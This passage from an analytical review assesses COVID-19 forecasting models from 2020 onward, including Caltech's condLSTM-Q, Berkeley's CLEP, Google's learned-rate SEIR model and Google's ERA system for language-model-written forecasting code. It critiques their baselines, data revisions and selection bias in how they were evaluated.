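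In the hub's results, IHME's absolute error was 18% below the persistence baseline's, so a model that matched IHME probably beat persistence too. But that figure is for weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead, over a much longer period, so it is only indirect evidence about daily deaths in the summer of 2020.

### Good state totals from bad county forecasts

condLSTM-Q's main selling point was its county forecasts. Jo and colleagues suggest that state officials could use them to move resources within a state, and they show maps on which the model identified hot spots in the Southwest in August. The IHME comparison cannot support this use, because county errors can cancel out in a state total. If a model predicts ten deaths in one county and none in its neighbour, and the reverse happens, the state total is correct, but officials who relied on the forecast would have sent ventilators to the wrong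 county.

IHME published no county forecasts, but the team could have made some by dividing each IHME state forecast among the counties in proportion to their recent deaths. If condLSTM-Q had beaten those forecasts, it would have shown that the network could predict something about where within a state people would die. The class results are the nearest substitute for that comparison, and they show that condLSTM-Q was a good county model in late May, though not the best in the class.

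The state test also reduced the network's nine quantiles to one number, so it did not assess how well the network estimated uncertainty, which the team had trained it to do.

### The class's combined model

Abu-Mostafa kept eight graduate students and 18 undergraduates on for the summer to merge the best parts of the class's models. The combined model, also called CS156, weighted each model based on its performance over the previous weeks. He launched it on 24 August 2020, and it joined the US hub as Caltech-CS156, which Cramer and colleagues list among the hub's teams.

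Caltech's *Researchers hope the model can inform public health decision-making amid the pandemic* says the model "dramatically outperforms other models". As evidence, the announcement reports that the model was more accurate than the hub's ensemble in 58% of 1,500 comparisons up to 25 November. It also says the model routinely beat IHME's projections, but gives no figures for that comparison.

A 58% win rate against an ensemble that few models beat is respectable but not dramatic. It also doesn't measure the size of the errors. A model that is closer by ten deaths in 58 of 100 comparisons and further off by 20 in the other 42 has the larger average error. The 1,500 comparisons are also weaker evidence than 1,500 independent ones would be, because the model had been public for only 13 weeks and forecasts for different states in the same week tend to succeed or fail together.

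The announcement concerns the combined model, and its claims do not carry over to condLSTM-Q, which Jo and colleagues kept running separately.

### The winter

While their paper was under review, Jo and colleagues kept running condLSTM-Q until mid-June 2021, retraining it on each day's new data but keeping the same structure and inputs. According to the journal version, by Jo, Kim and colleagues (2022), the network forecast far more deaths nationally at the beginning of 2021 than officials reported, especially towards the end of its two-week range. Its forecasts became reasonable again after mid-February.

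The IHME comparison covers only May to October 2020, so it does not include this failure. The abstract also omits it and describes the model's performance as robust. The researchers deserve credit for keeping the model running and publishing the result, which few teams outside the hubs did. But a model that goes badly wrong for several weeks around the deadliest part of the pandemic so far is not robust in the sense that matters to a hospital.

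They consider vaccination as a possible cause, since the network had no input for it. They give the start of US vaccinations as December 2021, a misprint for December 2020. They also note that less than 4% of the population had received even one dose by 22 January 2021, which weakens this explanation. The delay between infection and reported death weakens it further, because a vaccination in January could not prevent a death from an infection in December. They add that hospital treatment had improved since the spring, so the network may have learned from the first two waves to predict more deaths per case than occurred in the third.

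Better treatment may well have contributed, but it was introduced gradually, so it does not easily explain why the errors appeared in January and disappeared in February. The turn of the wave probably mattered more. The hub's death models also tended to forecast too many deaths once a wave was receding, and the ensemble's one-week forecasts performed worst in mid-January. A network that uses only seven days of data at a time is especially prone to this problem. It may also have treated a catch-up in reporting after the holidays as a new rise. Jo and colleagues did not test any of these explanations, for example by retraining the network without the spring data.

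They propose dropping old data when the relationship between cases and deaths has changed. This would have removed the first wave and any outdated link between cases and deaths that the network had learned from it, but also a good part of the few examples of declining waves in its training data. They also propose adding inputs such as the vaccination rate and retraining on data from the start of the pandemic. This could hardly have helped in January 2021, because the vaccination rate was zero in nearly every training example, which left too little variation for the network to learn its effect. Someone running a compartmental model could have entered an estimate of the vaccine's effect from the clinical trials.

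## The Berkeley and Google county models, and other county forecasts of 2020

Besides the Caltech class, two better-known groups forecast deaths by county in 2020. Bin Yu's group at the University of California, Berkeley, extended each county's recent trend with simple formulas. Researchers at Google Cloud built an epidemic model and trained it to estimate its rates from local data. Google compared its model with IHME's for states and with Berkeley's for counties, and Google's model had the lower error on every date in the published comparisons.

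### Two trends for each county

The Berkeley model, CLEP ("combined linear and exponential predictors"), forecasts each county's cumulative deaths up to two weeks ahead. Altieri and colleagues describe it in *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts*. They tried five predictors and got the best results by combining two of them.

The linear predictor fits a straight line to the county's cumulative deaths over the last four days and extends it:

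L(t + k) = a + b(t + k)

where t is the last day with data and k is the number of days ahead. The slope b is a weighted average of the last three daily death counts, so this predictor is close to a persistence forecast of daily deaths.

The "expanded shared" predictor uses one formula for all counties and allows for exponential growth. Its expected total for the next day is

E(t + 1) = exp[β₀ + β₁ log(D + 1) + β₂ log(C + 1) + β₃ log(Dₙ + 1) + β₄ log(Cₙ + 1)]

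where D is the county's deaths so far, C is its cases, and Dₙ and Cₙ are the deaths and cases in neighbouring counties. To look further ahead, the program puts each day's forecast back into the formula as the new D. The other three inputs date from k days before the day it is forecasting, so it never needs a case count that does not exist yet.

This repetition compounds any mistake. If the formula overstates daily growth by 5%, the forecast is about double what it should be after 14 days (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98). The linear predictor's errors can't compound this way, but it misses the start of a wave.

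### How CLEP chooses between them

Every morning, CLEP gives each predictor a weight based on its three-day-ahead forecasts for the past week:

w ∝ exp[−0.5 × Σ 0.5ʲ × |√forecast − √reported|]

Here j counts back from yesterday (j = 0) to six days earlier (j = 6), so an error loses half its influence each day. The program calculates the weights separately for each county and scales them to add up to 1.

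Suppose a county had reported 100 deaths by yesterday. The linear predictor had forecast 81 and the exponential one 144, and both were exactly right on the six days before. On the square-root scale the errors are 1 and 2, so the raw weights are exp(−0.5) = 0.61 and exp(−1) = 0.37, which become 62% and 38% when scaled to add up to 100%. If the linear predictor now forecasts 120 deaths a week from now and the exponential one 180, CLEP's forecast is 0.62 × 120 + 0.38 × 180, or about 143. If both predictors are right today, tomorrow's weights will be 56% and 44%.

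The raw errors in this example are 19 and 44 deaths. Without the square roots, the linear predictor would get more than 250,000 times the weight of the other. Altieri and colleagues found that using raw errors did shrink some weights to almost nothing.

### Intervals from recent mistakes

CLEP's prediction intervals also come from its recent errors. For each of the last five days, the program takes the forecast it made k days earlier and calculates

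Δ = |reported / forecast − 1|

The interval then runs from F(1 − Δmax) to F(1 + Δmax), where F is the new forecast and Δmax is the largest of the five errors. If the largest recent error was 20%, a forecast of 143 has an interval of about 114 to 172. The lower end can't go below the number of deaths already reported.

If the new error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, it will be the largest one time in six. The interval should therefore contain the outcome about five times in six, or 83% of the time. Altieri and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption probably doesn't hold over a whole epidemic. When growth speeds up, the next error is likely to be larger than the last five.

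Measured coverage was higher than 83%. Across all counties, the seven-day intervals contained 96% of outcomes from 11 May to 20 June 2020, and the 14-day intervals contained 97%. But more than 70% of counties had two deaths or fewer by 1 May. When a county has had no deaths, a forecast of zero comes with an interval from zero to zero, which is correct until the first death. In the 700 or so counties with at least ten deaths, average coverage was 88% at both horizons. That is still better than the coverage of most of the hub's models, but the typical 14-day interval in these counties was about as wide as the county's total death count.

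### CLEP's record to June 2020

The table shows average absolute errors for counties with at least ten deaths, on the median day between 22 March and 20 June:

| Predictor | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| CLEP | 10.6 deaths (15%) | 22.5 deaths (26%) |
| Linear | 12.1 (19%) | 25.5 (33%) |
| Expanded shared | 23.0 (19%) | 36.6 (31%) |
| Separate exponential curve for each county | 24.3 (40%) | 105.6 (226%) |
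| Shared formula with demographic data | 217.6 (62%) | over 1,000 (552%) |

CLEP's error in deaths was a modest 12% lower than the linear predictor's at both horizons. The linear predictor is nearly a persistence forecast, so this comparison is the closest the paper comes to testing CLEP against a baseline. CLEP's real advantage is probably a little smaller, because Altieri and colleagues chose many of the settings by checking which worked best on the same epidemic. The linear predictor did better on bad days. At 14 days, its error exceeded 57 deaths on a tenth of days, while CLEP's exceeded 82 equally often.

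Some of CLEP's largest errors followed a reporting change. On 14 April, New York added 3,778 probable deaths at once, and CLEP projected the jump forward as growth. Its 14-day forecasts for 28 April had an average error of 91.9 deaths per county, which fell to 29.5 when the team removed the jump from the data.

The demographic predictor, which used county data on age, smoking, diabetes, heart disease and intensive-care beds, was by far the worst of the five. The team also tried adding social distancing to the better predictors, without success. Local data may still be useful, but in spring 2020 adding it could easily make a forecast worse.

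The Berkeley team published new forecasts every day, but the results in the table are retrospective. The team recalculated them from the counts that USAFacts showed on 21 June, which included some later corrections. They present 11 May to 20 June as a check on methods they had settled before 10 May, except for the switch to square roots in the weights. However, after submitting their first draft in mid-May, they also began preventing forecasts from falling over time, which improved both the forecasts and the intervals.

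The non-profit Response4Life used the forecasts to decide which hospitals needed medical supplies most urgently. The team divided each county's deaths among its hospitals in proportion to their staff, then ranked the hospitals by deaths so far and new deaths forecast for the next week. An error of ten deaths in a large county might not change the ranking much.

### Google's epidemic model with learned rates

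In *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting*, Arık, Li and colleagues (2020) at Google extended an SEIR model with compartments for people in hospital, in intensive care and on ventilators. They also split infected people into diagnosed and undiagnosed. In the model, a newly infected person starts out undiagnosed, then either recovers without being diagnosed or gets a diagnosis. Only diagnosed people can go to hospital or die.

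An ordinary SEIR model has a fixed rate for each of these moves. Google's model calculates most of its rates afresh for every place and day:

rate = U / (1 + exp[−(c + b + w·x)])

Here x is a list of local data, such as mobility, school closures, population density and recent cases. The weights w and the constant c are the same everywhere, and b is an adjustment for each place. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the rate cannot exceed its upper limit U.

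U is 1 for the rate at which infected people pass on the virus. If the sum in brackets is 0, the rate is 0.5 a day. If people then travel less and the sum falls to −1, the rate falls to 0.27 a day.

| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The compartments and the moves between them | Set by the team |
| Which data may affect which rate | Set by the team |
| The upper limit of each rate | Set by the team |
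| The weight of each kind of data | Learned, shared by all places |
| The adjustment for each place | Learned, with a penalty for large values |
| The number of undiagnosed infections | Inferred, with no direct data |
| Mobility and other inputs after the forecast date | Forecast by a separate machine-learning program |

To train the model, the program runs the simulated epidemic, compares it with reported cases, deaths and hospital figures, and adjusts the weights to reduce the differences. It holds back the most recent days of data to choose settings, then trains a little longer with those days included.

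The training also penalises implausible reproduction numbers. The formula that Arık and colleagues derive for the reproduction number can be rearranged as

R = βᵤ/(γ + ρᵤ) + [γ/(γ + ρᵤ)] × β_d/m

The first term is the number of people someone infects before diagnosis, where βᵤ is the daily transmission rate, γ the rate of diagnosis and ρᵤ the rate of recovery without diagnosis. The second is the chance of being diagnosed multiplied by the number infected afterwards, where β_d is the transmission rate after diagnosis and m is the rate at which diagnosed people recover, die or enter hospital. With βᵤ = 0.3, γ = 0.05, ρᵤ = 0.1, β_d = 0.1 and m = 0.1, R is 2 + ⅓ × 1, or about 2.3. The penalty applies when R is above 5.

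A pure neural network such as condLSTM-Q has to learn from examples how cases lead to deaths. Google's model has that sequence built in and learns only how fast people move through it. This is sensible when data cover a few months, but it makes the model depend on its assumptions. For example, the model cannot represent a batch of probable deaths among people who were never tested, like New Jersey's in June 2020.

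### How much the local data helped

Arık and colleagues removed parts of the model and repeated its 14-day state forecasts. The table gives the average absolute error in deaths per state:

| Version | 25 May | 1 June | 8 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32.9 | 23.8 | 26.5 |
| Full model with fixed rates | 69.2 | 36.8 | 28.7 |
| Standard SEIR with learned rates | 50.0 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Standard SEIR with fixed rates | 87.3 | 76.1 | 71.0 |
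| Full model without the final training on recent days | 94.1 | 78.7 | 65.8 |

Learning the rates from local data cut the full model's error by 52% on the first date, 35% on the second and 8% on the third. The advantage may have shrunk as the record of deaths grew, though three dates a week apart are too few to establish a trend. The final training on recent days made a larger difference on every date.

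The fitted weights look reasonable. More mobility raised the model's transmission rate, while school closures, bans on gatherings and stay-at-home orders lowered it. The weights are weak evidence about which policies worked, because governments introduced many of the policies within days of each other and people were already staying at home.

### Six dates against IHME

In the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, Arık and colleagues compare their state forecasts with IHME's. The figures are average absolute errors in deaths per state, 12 days ahead:

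| Forecast date (2020) | Google | IHME | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | 128.6 | 146.8 | −12% |
| 19 May | 56.1 | 116.1 | −52% |
| 9 June | 43.4 | 60.5 | −28% |
| 23 June | 81.4 | 99.8 | −18% |
| 25 August | 36.3 | 106.3 | −66% |
| 22 September | 40.7 | 69.6 | −42% |

Google's error was 35% lower than IHME's on average, a much clearer advantage than condLSTM-Q had. IHME used its hybrid model on the first two dates and its spline model on the rest.

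These must be errors in cumulative deaths. In the Caltech comparison, which used daily deaths, even a forecast of zero had an RMSE of 37.6 per state in the two weeks from 21 August, and IHME's RMSE was 21.9. An average error of 106.3 daily deaths four days later is not possible. A cumulative error of 106.3 spread over 12 days is about nine deaths a day.

When forecasts are scored on cumulative deaths, any gap between a model's starting total and the reference count carries through the whole forecast. If IHME's total for a state was 80 deaths below the Johns Hopkins count on the first day, because it used another source or older data, its forecast would stay 80 too low even if it predicted every later day's deaths correctly. IHME's comparison of global models corrected for these gaps, but Arık and colleagues describe no such adjustment.

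The dates may not match exactly either. IHME published on different days from Google's test dates, so Arık and colleagues compared the two at 12 days instead of their usual 14. It isn't clear how old the data behind each IHME forecast were.

condLSTM-Q's biggest win over IHME also came in late August, so IHME's forecasts may have been unusually poor at that time.

### Youyang Gu and the corrected counts

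An earlier version of *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* shows how much the handling of death counts can matter. It compares Google's state forecasts with those from Youyang Gu's SEIR simulation. The published paper repeats the comparison for dates one day later. All the figures are average absolute errors over 14 days:

| Forecast date (2020) | Google, earlier | Gu, earlier | Google, published | Gu, published |
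|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or 19 May | 52.8 | 66.4 | 35.8 | 46.5 |
| 25 or 26 May | 36.4 | 67.9 | 29.4 | 37.7 |
| 1 or 2 June | 26.7 | 60.9 | 32.8 | 26.5 |
| 8 or 9 June | 24.5 | 57.8 | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| 15 or 16 June | 38.2 | 70.4 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| 22 or 23 June | 51.6 | 91.8 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| 29 or 30 June | 40.7 | 63.3 | 46.5 | 35.1 |
| Mean | 38.7 | 68.4 | 38.4 | 37.8 |

In the earlier version, Google's average error was 43% lower than Gu's, but in the published one the two are nearly equal. Gu's forecasts could not have improved that much in a day, so the likely cause is a change in the data. For the published paper, Arık and colleagues trained on the counts that had been reported by each forecast date and scored every model against those reported when the forecast period ended, because states had heavily revised their past counts. If the earlier version used later corrections, Google's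 model had information that Gu lacked.

The earlier errors support this explanation. On 8 June, Gu's average error was 46.6 deaths per state over the first five days, and it rose only to 57.8 over 14 days. Most of the error was therefore present almost from the start, as it would be if Gu's totals and the corrected totals began at different levels.

The change also narrowed Google's lead over IHME. At 12 days, the lead was 45% for 22 June in the earlier version and 18% for 23 June in the published one. Even in the earlier version, IHME was slightly ahead on one date, 27 April, with an average 14-day error of 121.1 against Google's 126.3.

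Arık and colleagues write that their model beats all the others except Gu's by a large margin. This is mostly true, though a University of Texas model also did better on 30 June (34.1 against 46.5). They point out that Gu optimised for deaths alone, while their model also forecasts cases and hospital use, and its forecasts can be explained. These are advantages, but the extra data and compartments did not make its forecasts of state deaths in those seven weeks more accurate overall than those from Gu's one-person simulation.

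Google's rivals had published their forecasts at the time, but nothing in the paper indicates that Google had. Using the counts available at the time removes one advantage of hindsight, but others remain. Between the two versions, for example, the team replaced its method for forecasting mobility and cut the upper limit on the transmission rate from 10 to 1, when the outcomes for May and June were already known. The team later carried out a prospective evaluation in the United States and Japan, which is a stronger test, but the 2020 comparisons remain retrospective.

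### What empty counties do to an average

Google's county results look even better than its state results. These are average absolute errors in cumulative deaths over seven days, across more than 3,000 counties:

| Forecast date (2020) | Google | CLEP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 0.80 | 1.82 |
| 9 June | 1.02 | 1.79 |
| 16 June | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| 21 July | 1.11 | 2.11 |
| 28 July | 1.33 | 2.68 |
| 11 August | 1.36 | 2.33 |
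| 18 August | 1.35 | 2.27 |

Google's error was 41 to 56% lower. In the earlier version of the paper, the error of its seven-day forecasts on five dates in May and June was only 14 to 27% lower than CLEP's.

An average error of less than one death per county is small mainly because so many counties had hardly any deaths. Berkeley's own figure for CLEP's error seven days ahead was 10.6, because it left out counties with fewer than ten deaths. If the average error is 7 deaths in 700 larger counties and 0.1 in the other 2,400, the average over all of them is (4,900 + 240)/3,100, or about 1.7. Including the smaller counties cuts the average error to about a quarter without improving the forecasts for the larger ones.

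If both models are almost perfect in the small counties, including those counties shrinks both averages and leaves the ratio between them about the same. But errors in small counties can also determine which model has the lower average. If CLEP forecast one death too many in each of those 2,400 counties, that would add 0.77 to its average, about three-quarters of Google's lead on 2 June. Something like this seems to have happened. In the earlier version, Arık and colleagues found that both models tended to forecast too many deaths, and that CLEP's excess was largest relative to Google's in the counties with the fewest deaths. CLEP's shared formula was fitted only to days after a county's third death, so it may have forecast growth where there was none. Google also did better in most groups of larger counties, so the small ones do not explain its whole lead.

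CLEP may also have scored somewhat worse because it used counts from USAFacts, while Google scored it against counts from Johns Hopkins. Altieri and colleagues compared USAFacts with the New York Times and found that fewer than 1% of counties differed by more than five deaths on any day, though a few differed by over 100. If 30 counties differed by 30 deaths each, that would add 0.3 to the average error.

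Neither team compares its model with the simplest forecast, that nobody else will die. The Caltech class results allow a rough estimate of that forecast's error. Counties averaged about 0.31 deaths a day in late May and early June, so a forecast of no new deaths would be too low by 0.31 on the first day, 0.62 on the second and so on. The average error would be 0.31 × 4 = 1.2 deaths over seven days and 0.31 × 7.5 = 2.3 over 14.

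| Forecast | 7 days from 2 June | 14 days from 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| No new deaths anywhere (estimate) | about 1.2 | about 2.3 |
| CLEP | 1.82 | 3.10 |

By this estimate, Google's error was about a third lower than the error from forecasting no new deaths, and CLEP's was higher than both. CLEP had some value, since it beat a straight-line trend in the larger counties. But its small overpredictions in thousands of counties with few deaths, and perhaps the mismatch in sources, probably outweighed what it got right elsewhere. Halving CLEP's error on this measure is therefore weaker evidence for Google's model than it seems.

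Percentage errors, by contrast, are undefined when no one has died and can be very large when only one person has, which is one reason to exclude small counties. A fairer report would group counties by size and give the error and a baseline for each group.

### An influenza network meets a new disease

In *Adaptive County Level COVID-19 Forecast Models* (2020), Doe, Seekins and colleagues at the University of Maine adapted an LSTM network that other researchers had designed to forecast seasonal flu by state and county. The network had about a million parameters, far too many to fit to a few months of COVID-19 data, so they trained it on 1,024 simulated epidemics. The simulations came from an SEIR model in which people also travelled between counties.

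They then forecast confirmed cases in every county from 18 to 31 May 2020. The table converts their mean squared errors to RMSE:

| Forecast | RMSE (cases per county) | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 329 | none |
| Influenza network, best version | 3,391 | 1,038,405 |
| Influenza network, worst version | 4,353 | 1,038,405 |
| CLEIR-Net, best single version | 266 | 10,945 |
| CLEIR-Net, average of 20 versions | 264 | not given |

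The influenza network's error was at least ten times that of the no-change forecast. The network had learned the simulated epidemics almost perfectly, so the error probably came from differences between the simulations and the real epidemic. The result doesn't show that LSTMs in general are unsuited to forecasting COVID-19.

The team's fix, CLEIR-Net, was trained on real data and had far fewer parameters. A small LSTM reduces the national case count to a few signals. The model scales these signals separately for each county, and a final layer, shared by all counties, adds information such as population and location. Its best forecasts were for New York and four nearby states, where cases were levelling off. It did badly in states such as Arkansas and Wisconsin, where cases were accelerating. This is a natural weakness of a model that derives every county's forecast from one national pattern.

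CLEIR-Net's 20% improvement on the no-change forecast is also less impressive than it seems. The case counts appear to be running totals, since the model adds its forecast of each day's change to the previous day's count. If so, the no-change forecast assumes no new cases for two weeks, at a time when there were thousands every day. Extending the previous week's trend in a straight line would have given a forecast that was much harder to beat. A single two-week period is also little evidence.

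### Learning from the neighbours

Two other teams tried to improve county forecasts by using data from other places. *High-resolution Spatio-temporal Model* (Zhu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2020) uses a linear model to forecast weekly deaths in 3,144 counties. The model's inputs are cases and deaths over the previous two weeks, in the county itself and in other counties, along with mobility, population and the share of older people.

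If every county could affect every other, the model would have 79 million coefficients to estimate from only about 85,000 data points. The team allowed links only between adjacent counties and with ten big-city "hubs", which cut the number of coefficients to fewer than 80,000. That was still nearly one per data point, so they also penalised large coefficients.

Removing the links between counties raised the average error from 1.63 to 1.99 deaths, and removing mobility raised it to 5.73. But these errors measure how well the model fits the data used to train it, so they are weak evidence of how well it forecasts. The paper also calls the second change a 72% increase because it divides by the larger error, but the error actually rose to three and a half times its original size.

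In the forecasting test, Zhu and colleagues added up their one-week-ahead county forecasts by state and compared them with forecasts from IHME and three other models for 11 October 2020 to January 2021. They describe their model as competitive with the others. That claim is fair but limited, because their forecasts were retrospective while the others were live, and the test had no persistence baseline, which is hard to beat at one week.

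Researchers at Facebook forecast confirmed cases instead. Le, Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Neural Relational Autoregression for High-Resolution COVID-19 Forecasting*, calculate the expected number of cases in county i as

λᵢ = βᵢ(t) × Σ wᵢⱼ(ℓ) yⱼ(t − ℓ)

The sum covers recent case counts y in all counties j, at delays of ℓ days, and the weights w determine how much each county's past cases contribute to the total for county i. A neural network then supplies βᵢ(t), a number between 0 and 1 that scales the total down to reflect local precautions. The network learns this number from data on mobility, weather, testing, doctor visits and symptom surveys.

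The model also allows counts to vary more than a Poisson distribution does. Facebook used a negative binomial distribution, which has a variance of μ + μ²/ν, where μ is the expected count and ν is a number fitted to the data. For a county with 4 expected cases, the variance is 4 under a Poisson distribution and 12 under a negative binomial with ν = 2. An isolated cluster of ten cases is therefore less improbable under the negative binomial and distorts the fitted trend less. In Facebook's tests, the negative binomial version was more accurate than the Poisson version at every forecast horizon.

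The links between counties mattered more. Without them, forecasts were acceptable for a day or two and then deteriorated quickly. The full model ranked first at every horizon against 15 county models from the US hub, including LNQ-ens1, the hub's best case model. It also usually beat Google's county case forecasts from May and June. Le and colleagues ranked the models by absolute error averaged over all counties, so a model could rank first mostly because of its forecasts for big cities. Facebook and Google produced their forecasts after the fact, while the hub teams' forecasts were live.

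## Machine-learning models scored under hub rules, from 2020 to the 2025-26 season

Most of the teams that made county forecasts in 2020 chose their own test dates, comparison models and scores, usually after the outcomes were available. In a forecast hub, the organisers instead set the targets and deadlines and score every entry in the same way.

Machine learning has had mixed results under these rules. LNQ-ens1, which was partly a neural network, made the best case forecasts in the US hub until its submissions ended in June 2021. For deaths, two neural-network entries qualified for the hub's 79-week evaluation, and both scored worse than a good compartmental model. In late 2025 Google began submitting forecasts from programs written by a language model.

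### Two neural networks in the death forecasts

GT-DeepCOVID, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, learned how recent data relate to later deaths without simulating how people infect each other. UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM, from the University of California, San Diego, and Northeastern University, combined machine learning with such a simulation. *DeepGLEAM* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that learns to correct GLEAM, a mechanistic model (one that simulates transmission).

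GLEAM divides the world into more than 3,200 areas centred on airports and other transport hubs, according to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2021). It simulates the epidemic by age group, with an element of chance. The team also adjusts the fatality rate separately for each state, because states may differ in how completely they report. DeepGLEAM's forecast is then

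deaths = GLEAM's simulated deaths + the network's correction

If GLEAM forecasts 200 deaths in a state where it has recently been about 30 too low, the network might add 30. This network has less to learn than one that must predict all 230 deaths, which helps when there is little training data. But it can correct only the kinds of error in its training data. In their own tests, Wu and colleagues found that the corrected forecasts improved on GLEAM's.

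In the evaluation by Cramer and colleagues, GT-DeepCOVID had a relative weighted interval score (WIS) of 0.75 and DeepGLEAM 0.83, so their errors were 25% and 17% below the persistence baseline's. GT-DeepCOVID tied with SIKJalpha and did better than IHME, which scored 0.79. The compartmental model UMass-MechBayes scored 0.63, much better than either network.

DeepGLEAM's 50% intervals contained 70% of outcomes, so they were too wide, whereas most hub models' intervals were too narrow. If DeepGLEAM's errors followed a normal distribution, its intervals were about 54% wider than they should have been, which would raise its expected WIS by only about 6%. With perfectly sized intervals, it would have scored about 0.79, about the same as IHME, so its central forecasts must account for most of the gap between its score and that of UMass-MechBayes.

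These results don't show whether neural networks are better or worse than compartmental models at forecasting deaths, because the teams also differed in their data, skill and weekly upkeep. DeepGLEAM is also hard to classify as one or the other, since most of its forecast may come from GLEAM.

The 2022 survey *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* notes that the COVID-19 hub's top five teams used both mechanistic and statistical methods, including one based on deep learning. It takes this as a sign that using varied methods is useful, especially in an ensemble. The ranking shows that several methods can work, but it doesn't show that combining different ones helps. Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from variety in the European hub.

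### Hospital admissions replace deaths

CDC's *Behind the Model* explains that the COVID-19 hub now collects forecasts of weekly hospital admissions. In June 2025 the hub also began accepting forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19. FluSight has collected forecasts of influenza admissions since the 2021–22 season, and CDC has recently launched a hub for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants and older people.

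Scores for hospital admissions are not comparable with the death scores of 2020–21. Admission comes well before death, so case counts give forecasters less warning of admissions than of deaths. But the COVID-19 hub's shortest horizon is now the current week, which requires little foresight.

Many models still failed to beat the baseline. Six of 23 beat it in 2021–22, the first influenza season with the new target, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024). The FluSight ensemble ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23.

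*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) examined ten seasons up to 2024–25 and found that no type of model was consistently the most accurate. Statistical models generally did better than machine-learning and mechanistic ones in the six seasons before COVID-19, when teams forecast doctor visits for flu-like illness. Their advantage was not consistent after the target changed to hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, and this association was statistically significant in four seasons.

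The ensemble was among the best forecasts every year, but single models do beat it. In the 2024–25 influenza season, a model called PSI-PROF had an average WIS of 128.6 against the ensemble's 140.8, about 9% lower, according to Delphi's *season summary 2025*. (Delphi is a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, unrelated to the MIT model of the same name.)

Neural networks no longer have to learn everything from a short epidemic record. *Chronos-2* (2026) presents a general-purpose model for forecasting time series and compares it with the ensemble of RespiCast, a European hub for respiratory infections. The model's short-term forecasts were competitive with the ensemble's, although it used only past incidence. Google instead uses a language model to write the software that makes the forecasts.

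### How the search writes a program

Google calls its system Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

1. The researchers give a language model the task, the data, the score to improve and, if they wish, an idea from the scientific literature.
2. The language model writes a forecasting program in Python.
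3. The system runs the program in isolation and scores its forecasts for weeks that it did not train on.
4. The system adds the program and its score to a tree, as a branch of the program it came from.
5. A formula chooses a program from anywhere in the tree. The language model receives that program's code and score and writes a new version, which goes back to step 3.

The scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs, and the system returns the best one.

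If the loop always revised the current best program, it could get stuck on small changes to one idea. The formula therefore gives extra credit to programs that it has not explored much:

priority = r + (1/n) × √N / (1 + V)

Here r is the program's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and n is the number of programs in the tree. V is 1 plus the number of programs descended from this one, and N is the sum of V over the whole tree.

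Suppose the tree has five programs. The best, B, already has two revisions, and the second-best, D, has none. The language model then revises B twice more, and both new versions are worse than everything else in the tree.

| Programs in the tree | Priority of B | Priority of D | Revised next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.17 | 1.08 | B |
| 6 | 1.12 | 1.11 | B |
| 7 | 1.10 | 1.13 | D |

After two failures the search turns to D, even though B still has the better score.

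Aygün and colleagues compared this search with simply asking for 1,000 separate programs and keeping the best. The task was influenza forecasting, and the tree had only 128 programs. The figures are WIS (lower is better), each from the best of three runs:

| Language model | Best of 1,000 attempts | Tree search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.55 | 93.07 | −13% |
| Mistral Medium | 95.73 | 87.98 | −8% |
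| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.03 | 84.56 | −1% |
| GPT-5 | 78.04 | 74.55 | −4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.39 | 72.70 | −21% |

Scores typically varied by about a point between runs, so the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 means little. The other differences are larger, but all the scores come from the validation weeks, which the search also used to choose its programs. The results show that the tree search is better at finding programs that score well on those weeks, but these programs will not necessarily forecast new weeks better.

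### Replaying the 2024–25 season

Choosing among hundreds of programs makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 500 programs are equally good, and their validation scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring program will look about 6 points better than average, but that lead will disappear on new data.

In the main COVID-19 test, Aygün and colleagues kept the weeks used for choosing programs separate from the weeks used for the final score. They ran a new search with Gemini 2.5 Flash for each forecasting period in the hub's 2024–25 season. For a period beginning on 1 January, the programs would train on data from August 2020 to about 20 November. The search would then select the program that scored best over the next six weeks, and that program would forecast from January onwards.

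The resulting forecasts had an average WIS of 26 across 52 states and territories and four horizons, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble. They also beat the ensemble in most of the 52 places. The 10% improvement is about the same as PSI-PROF's lead over the influenza ensemble that season, but PSI-PROF made its forecasts live.

The rolling windows stopped the search from choosing a program by its score on the weeks it was about to forecast, but did not remove every benefit of hindsight. The test used data available on 1 May 2025. If earlier weeks' counts came from that snapshot, the programs trained on corrections that the hub's teams did not have when they submitted. Such corrections still matter for hospital data; Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), which tracks the COVID-19 hub, has a section on states with large recent revisions.

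The researchers also knew how the season had gone when they designed the experiment, and the language model's training data may have included information about part of the season. Competing teams had to meet a weekly deadline even when they had bugs or missing data, while Google could rerun a failed search.

### Fourteen winners on three forecast dates

The study's best-known result, that 14 machine-written strategies beat the hub's ensemble, comes from a test that was separate from the replay of the season and much shorter. *Nature* published the paper on 19 May 2026, as Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*.

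The researchers first gave the system short public descriptions of eight models in the hub and had it write its own version of each. Six of the eight versions scored better than the original submissions. The other two lacked outside data that the original teams had used. A faithful copy of a model could also beat the original if it trained on corrected counts, so the better scores do not necessarily mean that the programs were better written.

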